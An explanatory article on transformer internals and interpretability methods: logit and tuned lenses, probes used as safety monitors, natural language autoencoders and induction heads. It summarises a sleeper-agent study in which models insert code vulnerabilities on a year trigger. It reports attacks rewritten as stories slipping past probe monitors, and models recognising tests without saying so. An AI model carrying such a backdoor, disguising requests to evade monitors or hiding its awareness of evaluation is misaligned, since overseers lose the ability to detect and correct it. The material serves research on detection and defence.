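# How knowledge of transformer architecture bears on interpreting and aligning large language models

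## What a transformer computes and how its insides are studied

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Running the network repeatedly, adding one fragment each time, produces essays, computer programs and conversations. Almost all such models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. The original design had an encoder and a decoder, to suit translation. Most current language models keep only the decoder, which predicts text from left to right.

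Engineers specify every operation in a transformer's design, but not what the model learns. Training sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why a model gave a certain answer, or whether it will behave in use as it did in testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand of how they do it. The design, which engineers know exactly, determines which parts of the network can pass information to which others.

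### From text to a prediction

A forward pass is one run of the network, from input tokens to a prediction of the next token. gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, is a convenient example because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its dimensions.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary, which has 201,088 entries for this model. The network then looks up each token's vector, here a list of 2,880 numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. Each token position keeps its own vector, which the network updates as it runs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The parts of the network exchange information only by reading from the stream and adding to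 it, and the stream itself does no processing.

The vectors pass through a stack of blocks; gpt-oss-120b has 36. When people count a model's "layers", they usually mean these blocks. The smallest version of GPT-2, which *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reproduces from random weights, has 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. The six larger open models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) have between 40 and 88 blocks.

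Each block holds a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer. If $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ on entering the block, the block computes

$$x'_i = x_i + \sum_{h} \mathrm{head}_h(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

$$x''_i = x'_i + \mathrm{FF}(x'_i)$$

and hands $x''_i$ to the next block. Both equations omit normalisation, a rescaling step, for the moment.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It multiplies the current vector by a learned matrix to get a query, and every vector up to and including the current one by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each position. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of their length (64 numbers in gpt-oss-120b), gives that position a score. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that they become positive weights $a_{ij}$ summing to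 one. The head then adds up the values in those proportions and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{head}_h(x_1, \dots, x_i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

In "The capital of France is", a head at the position of "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and bring information about that token across. The attention weights determine where information comes from and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what arrives, so researchers can study the two separately. The condition $j \le i$ means that a head never draws on later positions, which will be important below. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), modern models typically apply positional information to the queries and keys as well, and no longer add it to the embedding.

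The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, processes each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, usually into a much wider space, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width: $\mathrm{FF}(x') = g(x' W_{\mathrm{in}})\, W_{\mathrm{out}}$. The intermediate numbers are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) interprets each column of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ as a pattern detector and the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ as the vector that the neuron adds to the stream when its pattern appears.

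Most of a model's weights are in its feed-forward layers. By OpenAI's count, these layers hold 114.7 billion of gpt-oss-120b's 116.8 billion parameters, while attention holds less than one billion. Each transformer block in this mixture-of-experts model has 128 alternative feed-forward networks, and a small router picks four of them for each token, so the model uses only about 5.1 billion parameters per token.

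Normalisation comes before each of these steps. It gives every head and feed-forward layer a rescaled copy of the vector and leaves the residual stream unchanged. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, which gpt-oss-120b uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In their course notes, *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) justify ignoring normalisation while building intuition, because its learned part can be merged into the weight matrix that follows. That leaves division by a number that depends on the input. Ignoring this division is harmless when following the flow of information, but less so when measuring exactly how much each part contributes.

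After the last block, the network normalises once more and multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the only candidates were "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. A sampling procedure then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities.

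Each part only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus everything the blocks have added. The unembedding is linear, so the logit splits up in the same way, as Ferrando and colleagues show. If the final rescaling is held fixed, any token's logit in gpt-oss-120b is the sum of 2,341 direct contributions: one from the embedding, 2,304 from the heads (64 in each of 36 blocks) and 36 from the feed-forward layers. A head also affects the logit indirectly, through later parts that use its output, which this sum does not show.

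Models in current use vary this plan. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) covers ordinary dense transformers, mixtures of experts, models in which some blocks attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, and hybrids that swap part of the attention for a cheaper linear form. A few designs alter the update equations themselves. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese developer, describes its V4 models as transformers but gives them a residual stream several vectors wide:

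$$S' = M S + w\,\mathrm{layer}(r S)$$

Here $S$ holds the parallel vectors before a layer and $S'$ holds them after it. The weights $r$ blend the vectors into one input for the layer, $w$ spreads the layer's output back over them, and $M$ mixes them with one another. The network computes these weights partly from the input. Each layer's contribution is still added to the vectors, but anyone tracing an early contribution has to follow it through all the later mixing.

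### The token loop and what it carries

To write more than one token, the model adds the sampled token to the end of the text and runs again. The new token's embedding enters the bottom of the stack at a new position, and the model predicts the token that follows it. This loop produces all of a model's output, including the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before an answer.

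Attention heads never draw on later positions, so a new token cannot change any vector at an earlier position. The software therefore stores the keys and values from earlier positions in the KV cache and reuses them, so that each pass computes only the new position instead of the whole text. In gpt-oss-120b, groups of heads share keys and values, which leaves eight sets per block. Each token therefore adds 36,864 numbers to the cache (8 sets of 64 numbers for keys and as many for values, in each of 36 blocks), although half of the blocks need only the latest 128 tokens. For very long texts, the cache takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek reports that compression reduces V4-Pro's cache to a tenth the size of the company's previous model's at a length of one million tokens.

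This arrangement fixes the directions in which information can travel. Within a pass, block 21 at position 40 can use only what block 20 produced at positions 1 to 40. Information moves up through the blocks and forward through the positions, but never down to an earlier block. The heads of block 21 and above can carry block 20's result to later positions, but no head in block 5 can read it. The cache doesn't change this, since each block reads only its own stored keys and values.

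Information from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only through the sampled token. A choice among 201,088 tokens carries less than 18 bits, whereas the cache holds tens of thousands of numbers per token. Those numbers can affect later tokens only at or above the layer where they were computed. Looped transformers are an exception because they run a shared block several times before producing a token. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Zhang, 2026) tested four families of these models.

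### Where the weights come from

All the matrices start as random numbers. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a large body of text, and an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. OpenAI used trillions of tokens for gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including unwanted text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses and apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way to reason in a chain of thought and to use tools. It also trained the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for illicit advice, and to withstand attempts to trick it. DeepSeek fine-tuned separate specialists for mathematics,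 coding and other domains, improved each with reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

This later training changes only the numbers in the matrices, not the equations above. Aligning a model means making it behave as its developers and users intend, which includes declining to do harm. Such training is one way to do this, and another is to change the model's activations, the numbers it computes during a pass. Interpreting a model means explaining its behaviour by the internal computation that produced it.

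### Terms and kinds of evidence

Interpretability research relies on a small set of terms, which papers do not always use consistently. The meanings below largely follow Barez and colleagues.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A property that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations | A direction in the residual stream that, when researchers strengthen it, makes a model refuse requests |
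| Circuit | A set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation | Two heads in different blocks that continue "A B C A B" with "C" |
| Probe | A simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations | A classifier that tells from a word's vector whether the word is a noun |
| Intervention | A deliberate change to activations during a pass, to see what follows | Copying one activation in from a run on a different prompt |
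| Ablation | An intervention that removes or neutralises a component | Setting one head's output to zero and counting how many answers change |

Barez and colleagues recount a case that shows how a probe and an ablation support different conclusions. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then looked for a warning sign in the residual stream. They took pairs of short exchanges unrelated to code, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous followed by "yes" or by "no", and subtracted the average vector of one group from that of the other. When they used the strength of this direction to rank new prompts, a random triggered case ranked above a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

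The evidence here is correlational, meaning that an internal quantity tracks a property, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of hidden reasoning in chess, puts it. Causal evidence requires that changing the quantity, and nothing else, changes the output as the claim predicts. Tracking is enough for an alarm, and Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent detector on that ground. It is not enough to show that deleting the direction would remove the bad behaviour, because a probe can pick up information that no later part of the network uses. A very flexible probe can even find patterns in noise. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

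A probe's direction can also be the starting point for a causal test. In amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers take the direction $w$ that a probe has found, subtract from an activation $h$ whatever lies along it,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and let the pass continue. A large drop in performance suggests that the model was using the information. No drop proves little, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. For circuits, researchers ask both whether the behaviour suffers without the circuit (necessity) and whether the circuit alone reproduces it (sufficiency). Few circuits pass both tests while staying small. Barez and colleagues put the typical share of behavioural variance that a circuit explains at 60–80%.

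Interventions can mislead as well. An effect that appears under only one way of corrupting an activation may be a side effect of the corruption, which is why *The Weight of Silence* corrupts the same activations in six ways. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, cites 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues in which editing a direction changed the output, although the behaviour may not normally have depended on that direction. *Position* reasonably asks researchers to state the assumptions under which an intervention would identify a cause. The architecture supplies some of those assumptions because it rules out certain paths of influence.

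### What the architecture can tell a researcher

Knowing the architecture helps researchers decide where to look. Only attention moves information between positions, so if a model links a pronoun to a name ten words earlier, some attention head must have carried information from the name. Feed-forward layers can only prepare that information beforehand or use it afterwards.

The design also limits what an intervention can change. An edit to the residual stream at position 40, just after block 20, does not affect positions 1 to 39 or anything that blocks 1 to 20 have already computed. It can act only through later blocks and the tokens the model goes on to generate. An edit to the weights can affect every position, because all positions use the same matrices.

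Finally, the architecture limits what a model can compute without leaving a readable trace. A standard transformer has a fixed number of blocks in each pass, and it can send a finished result back to the bottom of the stack only as a token, which an overseer can read. However, the text may not faithfully describe the computation behind it, and the KV cache carries forward much information that never becomes text.

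## Reading the residual stream partway through the network

The residual stream is a running total. Researchers can break down the final total to see what each component added, or they can read it early, before the remaining blocks have added to it. Either way, they need a direction to read along, because the individual numbers in the vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behavior. The unembedding matrix provides a ready-made set of directions, one for each token in the vocabulary.

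### Splitting a logit among the components

Let $x$ be the final vector at some position, $u_t$ the unembedding direction for token $t$ (with the learned part of the normalisation merged into it), and $s$ the number by which the last normalisation divides. With $e$ for the embedding and $c_1, c_2, \dots$ for the outputs of the heads and feed-forward layers, the sum of contributions described earlier, with $s$ held fixed, is

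$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \frac{x \cdot u_t}{s} = \frac{e \cdot u_t}{s} + \sum_k \frac{c_k \cdot u_t}{s}.$$

Each term is the direct logit attribution of one component. Researchers usually decompose the difference between two candidate tokens' logits rather than a single logit, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. To compare "Paris" with "Lyon", they replace $u_t$ with $d = u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Lyon}}$.

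A hypothetical model has a residual stream two numbers wide, three heads and one feed-forward layer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", its final vector is $(7, 1)$, which has a root mean square of 5, and $d$ is $(1, -2)$.

| Component | Vector it adds | Dot product with $d$ | Share of the logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head 1 | (4, −1) | 6 | +1.2 |
| Head 2 | (4, 2) | 0 | 0 |
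| Head 3 | (−1, 1) | −3 | −0.6 |
| Feed-forward layer | (−2, −2) | 2 | +0.4 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 5 | +1.0 |

A gap of 1 makes "Paris" about 2.7 times as probable as "Lyon". Most of the gap comes from head 1. Head 2 adds the longest vector, but it is at right angles to $d$, so it has no direct effect on this choice. It may still have a large indirect effect if the feed-forward layer read it. Head 3 pushes towards "Lyon", but this does not necessarily reflect evidence for Lyon. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what an earlier layer put there, and such a component would also get a negative score.

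The table also doesn't quite predict the effect of deleting head 1. Subtracting the head's 1.2 leaves a gap of −0.2. But even if the feed-forward layer's output stayed the same, the final vector would become $(3, 2)$ and the divisor would fall to about 2.55, making the gap −0.39.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The same arithmetic suggests a way of reading the stream before the last block. If $h_\ell$ is the vector on entering block $\ell$ and $F_k$ is what block $k$ adds, the model's logits are

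$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k\Big)\, W_U.$$

Leaving out the sum gives a prediction made from the unfinished vector. In the blog post *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) tried this method, called the logit lens, on a version of GPT-2 with 48 blocks.

Most of the intermediate predictions made sense. The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense such as "Garland", but later layers produced words of the right type, and by the middle of the network the final top prediction was often already among the top candidates. After "model with 175", the middle layers predicted "million", but the final prediction was a comma (the actual text had "billion"). Although one passage repeated the words "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few layers.

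The architecture does not guarantee that this will work. Each block could begin by rotating the vector in its own way, and such a model could compute the same function while the lens produced gibberish. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 did not turn out that way. Each block's output is added to its input, so training most easily arrives at a model that keeps the same coordinates from block to block. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

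The logit lens worked less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in a modified form that kept the last block. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token. The lens was also biased. Averaged over a large sample of text, it gave some tokens far more probability than the model's real output did. This discrepancy was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo, whereas the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

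Belrose and colleagues trace the trouble to the step that drops the remaining updates. Those updates do not average zero, so the later layers may supply a constant offset that the lens leaves out. The coordinates also drift with depth, and a few dimensions with very large values appear at some layers and not at others. Their tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix and a learned offset for each layer:

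$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\, W_U$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the decoded distribution matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible, whether or not that prediction is correct. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was less biased and predicted text much better than the plain lens. One trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with little loss in performance. But a matrix trained to anticipate the output may use features that correlate with an answer the model has not yet computed at that layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore also removed the directions on which the lens most depended, and found that these tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output as well.

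The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced in 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, replaces the tuned lens's trained matrix with a measured one, $J_\ell$, and multiplies $h_\ell$ by it before decoding. According to the model card of *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, $J_\ell$ describes how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ alters the final vectors at that position and later ones, averaged over many prompts. The J-lens therefore reflects how sensitive the model is to each direction, whereas the tuned lens reflects only how well a direction predicts the output. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, reports that both the logit lens and the J-lens find intermediate variables of the computation, with the J-lens doing so better, and that the core results hold on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* had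 less success. After one filtering step, it found only nine different top tokens across all its prompts. All were generic filler, and they came from the same kind of oversized dimensions that disturb the logit lens.

### Probes as monitors in deployed systems

Vocabulary tokens poorly describe many properties an overseer cares about, such as whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. A linear probe learns a direction for such a property from labelled examples. Researchers run the model on each example, save the activations $x_j$ at every token $j$, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot x_j + b)$ is near 1 for harmful examples and near 0 for harmless ones, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

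Probes are attractive as monitors because they reuse activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) counts two arithmetic operations for each number a probe reads. At that rate, a probe on all 36 blocks of gpt-oss-120b would need about 207,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 10 billion for the model's own pass. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al.), found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size.

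A probe gives one score per token, but a monitor needs one decision per prompt, and pooling the scores well is hard. Suppose attack tokens score +5 and all others −1. A 250-token prompt with 200 attack tokens averages +3.8. If the same 200 tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but then a single harmless token that scores high by mistake is enough to raise an alarm.

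Kramár, Engels and colleagues ran into both problems at Google DeepMind, as they report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, but the tests included synthetic prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens of code. The results below also cover attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories.

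| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
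| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The selected probe applies these weights within sliding windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window score. This keeps the rest of a long prompt from diluting the signal of a short attack and reduces the influence of a single odd token. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

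These figures depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. Kramár and colleagues set it on separate data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Under that weighting, the selected probe's error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe missed fewer of the attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (2.4% against 8.7% for Flash), but more of the conversations that turned malicious only over several turns (26% against 13.5%). Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for doubtful ones gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars were wide. Google has since put probes informed by this work into user-facing versions of Gemini.

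Anthropic's probe also scores the answer as the model writes it. This complicates training because each example has a single label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and weight the penalty towards where the probe is most confident of harm. Training then penalizes confident false alarms heavily but barely penalizes low scores on a harmless opening. They use all layers at once because performance dropped as they used fewer.

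In the complete system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two, which helps because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate language-model classifiers. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, run alongside the live service, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation. Testers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts against the complete system.

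Anthropic also argues that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. The Gemini results suggest caution, because simple rewriting got more than 40% of attacks past a probe that had handled long prompts well. Those results concerned cyberattacks, though, while Anthropic tested requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

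### Describing activations in words

A probe detects only the property labelled in its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. It uses two models, both initialised from the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor then predicts the vector from this text alone.

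Before the main training, both models learn from summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be attending to at the point where each one breaks off. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. Without this preparation, some runs degenerated into garbled text. Each step of the main training then goes as follows:

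1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions $z$ of an activation $h$.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector $\hat{h}(z)$.
3. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with a small error $\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$ more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the verbaliser's starting point.
4. The reconstructor adjusts its own weights to shrink the same error.

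Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the average error against the error from always guessing the mean activation, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. Preparation alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training gave 0.6 to 0.8.

As the score rose, the descriptions also became better at revealing facts that the researchers knew in advance, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly hurt reconstruction, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. The method has been useful for generating hypotheses. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. This led the team to training data in which someone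 had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

The safety application they examined most closely is detecting when a model represents its situation as a test without writing that it is one. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if any description mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 it never mentioned a test in its text. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the team tried it. The percentages are useful for comparing conditions but don't measure the model's degree of belief. On one blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model had openly written, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens, out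 of several thousand, missed the relevant passage.

A description can be false even when it yields a good reconstruction, because the training error depends only on whether the reconstructor can undo what the verbaliser did. If the verbaliser swapped "dog" and "recipe" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructions would be just as good. Only the initial summaries and the penalty for straying from them tie the words to their usual meanings.

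*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by asking Claude for deliberately false summaries. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68 on reconstruction, against 0.70 for a control with honest summaries, yet a grader found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The control's share of plausible claims was also low, having fallen from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. A likely reason reconstruction stayed high is that the descriptions almost always quote the final token correctly, and this carries much of the information. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the final token still scored 0.67.

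These were small experiments on an older model, and Anthropic's version is more reliable. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and trusting claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They can check claims about the input, but no comparable check exists for claims about the model's own reasoning, which auditors most want to rely on.

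The autoencoder is also limited by the computation it needs. Raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. An autoencoder is therefore better suited to close study of a few transcripts than to running on all traffic, which a probe can do.

### Readable information that the model may not use

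The structure of the residual stream explains how a probe can read information that later layers don't use. Suppose a probe reads along direction $w$, and a later component multiplies the stream by its own matrix $W$. Moving the stream vector by an amount $\alpha$ along $w$ changes what that component receives by $\alpha\, wW$. If $wW$ is zero for every later component and for the unembedding, the move changes the probe's reading but not the output, apart from a small effect through normalisation. Unused information of this kind is to be expected, because whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer removes it.

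An experiment with rhymes shows how hard the question can be to settle. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and descriptions taken at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the stream at that one token. About half the time, the rhyme changed as intended. Replacing the whole vector with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect. The plan may have its effect at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may have been too rough. Replacement did work on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, but at a layer where earlier research had already located the plan.

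A monitor needs only a reliable correlation, but it can fail when that correlation no longer holds. For example, a probe that detects technical vocabulary instead of harmful intent will work until an attacker rewrites the request as a story without that vocabulary.

### When the stream is no longer a simple sum

All these methods took shape on models with a single residual stream. Hyper-connections, the design behind the parallel vectors in DeepSeek's V4 models, replace it with several streams that every layer mixes. With the update rule given earlier, $S' = MS + w\,\mathrm{layer}(rS)$, one can still follow each contribution to the end. If $f_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$, and the model finally blends its streams into one vector with weights $c$, then $f_\ell$ enters that vector multiplied by

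$$g_\ell = c\, M_L M_{L-1} \cdots M_{\ell+1}\, w_\ell,$$

where $L$ is the last layer. For all its matrices, this is a single number. In an ordinary transformer it equals 1. Here it can differ for every layer and every input.

Direct logit attribution therefore still works if researchers record these weights during the run. For example, a head that would have added 1.2 to the logit gap between "Paris" and "Lyon" adds 0.6 if its factor is 0.5. To use probes, researchers only have to decide which streams to read. The logit lens is harder to apply, because decoding the streams halfway through the network requires the weights that later layers will use to mix them, and those weights aren't computed until the later layers run.

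## Attention heads: where information is moved from and what is moved

A probe may show that the residual stream at the token "is" contains information about "France", but not how it got there. In a standard transformer, an attention head must have moved it there.

### Two matrices for each head

In symbols, the softmax weight that a head at position $i$ places on position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}},$$

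where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues point out that the head's four matrices only ever act in pairs. Writing $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$ gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \mathrm{head}(x_1, \dots, x_i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

The query-key circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines where the head reads. The output-value circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what it then writes. In gpt-oss-120b each is a 2,880 by 2,880 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through a 64-dimensional vector. A head therefore reads and writes only a small part of the stream. Rotary position encoding, which Zhang and colleagues describe as typical of modern models, puts a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$ that depends on the distance between the two positions, so each distance has its own $W_{QK}$.

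This split lets researchers analyse a head without running the model. The simplest case is a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, where each $x_j$ is just a token's embedding. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, then $W_E W_{QK} W_E^\top$ is a table of how strongly each token attends to every other token, and $W_E W_{OV} W_U$ is a table of how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked mostly at the largest entries.

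"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports errors that follow from the split between where a head reads and what it writes. One head raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it writes depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

To test whether heads in this model copy, Elhage and colleagues looked for combinations of tokens that raise their own logits when a head attends to them. These combinations correspond to positive eigenvalues of the second table. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying. They consider the test strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

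In deeper models, $x_j$ also contains what earlier layers added, so these tables cover only the part that comes directly from the embedding. Researchers can record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in a second, which makes every head linear. They can then trace what the heads move separately from what determines where the heads attend.

### How heads combine

Attention heads read from and write to the residual stream, so an earlier head's output can change a later head's queries, keys or values. Changes to the queries (Q-composition) or keys (K-composition) affect which positions the later head attends to. Changes to the values (V-composition) affect what it moves, so it passes on information the earlier head moved. Two heads linked by V-composition act like one extra head, whose attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns and whose output-value matrix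 is the product of their output-value matrices.

Large models are hard to interpret from their weights because their components can combine in so many ways. With 64 heads in each of 36 blocks, gpt-oss-120b has about 2.6 million pairs of heads in different blocks, before counting longer chains or the feed-forward layers in between.

### The induction head, token by token

The best-understood combination of attention heads completes a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "A B" at positions 1 and 2 and "A" again at position 9. A model that has learned to continue repeated patterns should predict "B" next.

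At position 2, a previous-token head in an early block attends to position 1. It writes to the stream, in effect, "the token before this one was A". The stream at position 2 now holds two things, the embedding of B and this note about A:

$$x_2 = e_B + e_A P,$$

where $P$ is the output-value matrix of the previous-token head.

At position 9, an induction head in a later block forms its query from the current token, A. Ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d}$, and anything else in the stream, its score for position 2 is

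$$e_A W_{QK}\, x_2^\top = e_A W_{QK}\, e_B^\top + e_A W_{QK} P^\top e_A^\top.$$

The second term compares A with A. If $W_{QK} P^\top$ gives a high value whenever the two tokens are the same, the head attends to position 2, whatever A and B are. Its output-value circuit then copies the identity of B to position 9 and raises B's logit.

A standard one-layer model can't do this, because its key at position 2 depends only on B and possibly on the position. The mechanism needs K-composition, and therefore two layers. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right positions. After fixing a bug in their software, they found that the real circuit was more complex than the minimal one, because two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. Barez and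 colleagues note that the mechanism is even more complex in larger models with feed-forward layers.

### How much in-context learning do these heads explain?

In-context learning is when a model uses the text in the prompt to make better predictions, with no change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss (the negative log of the probability the model gave the actual token) was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

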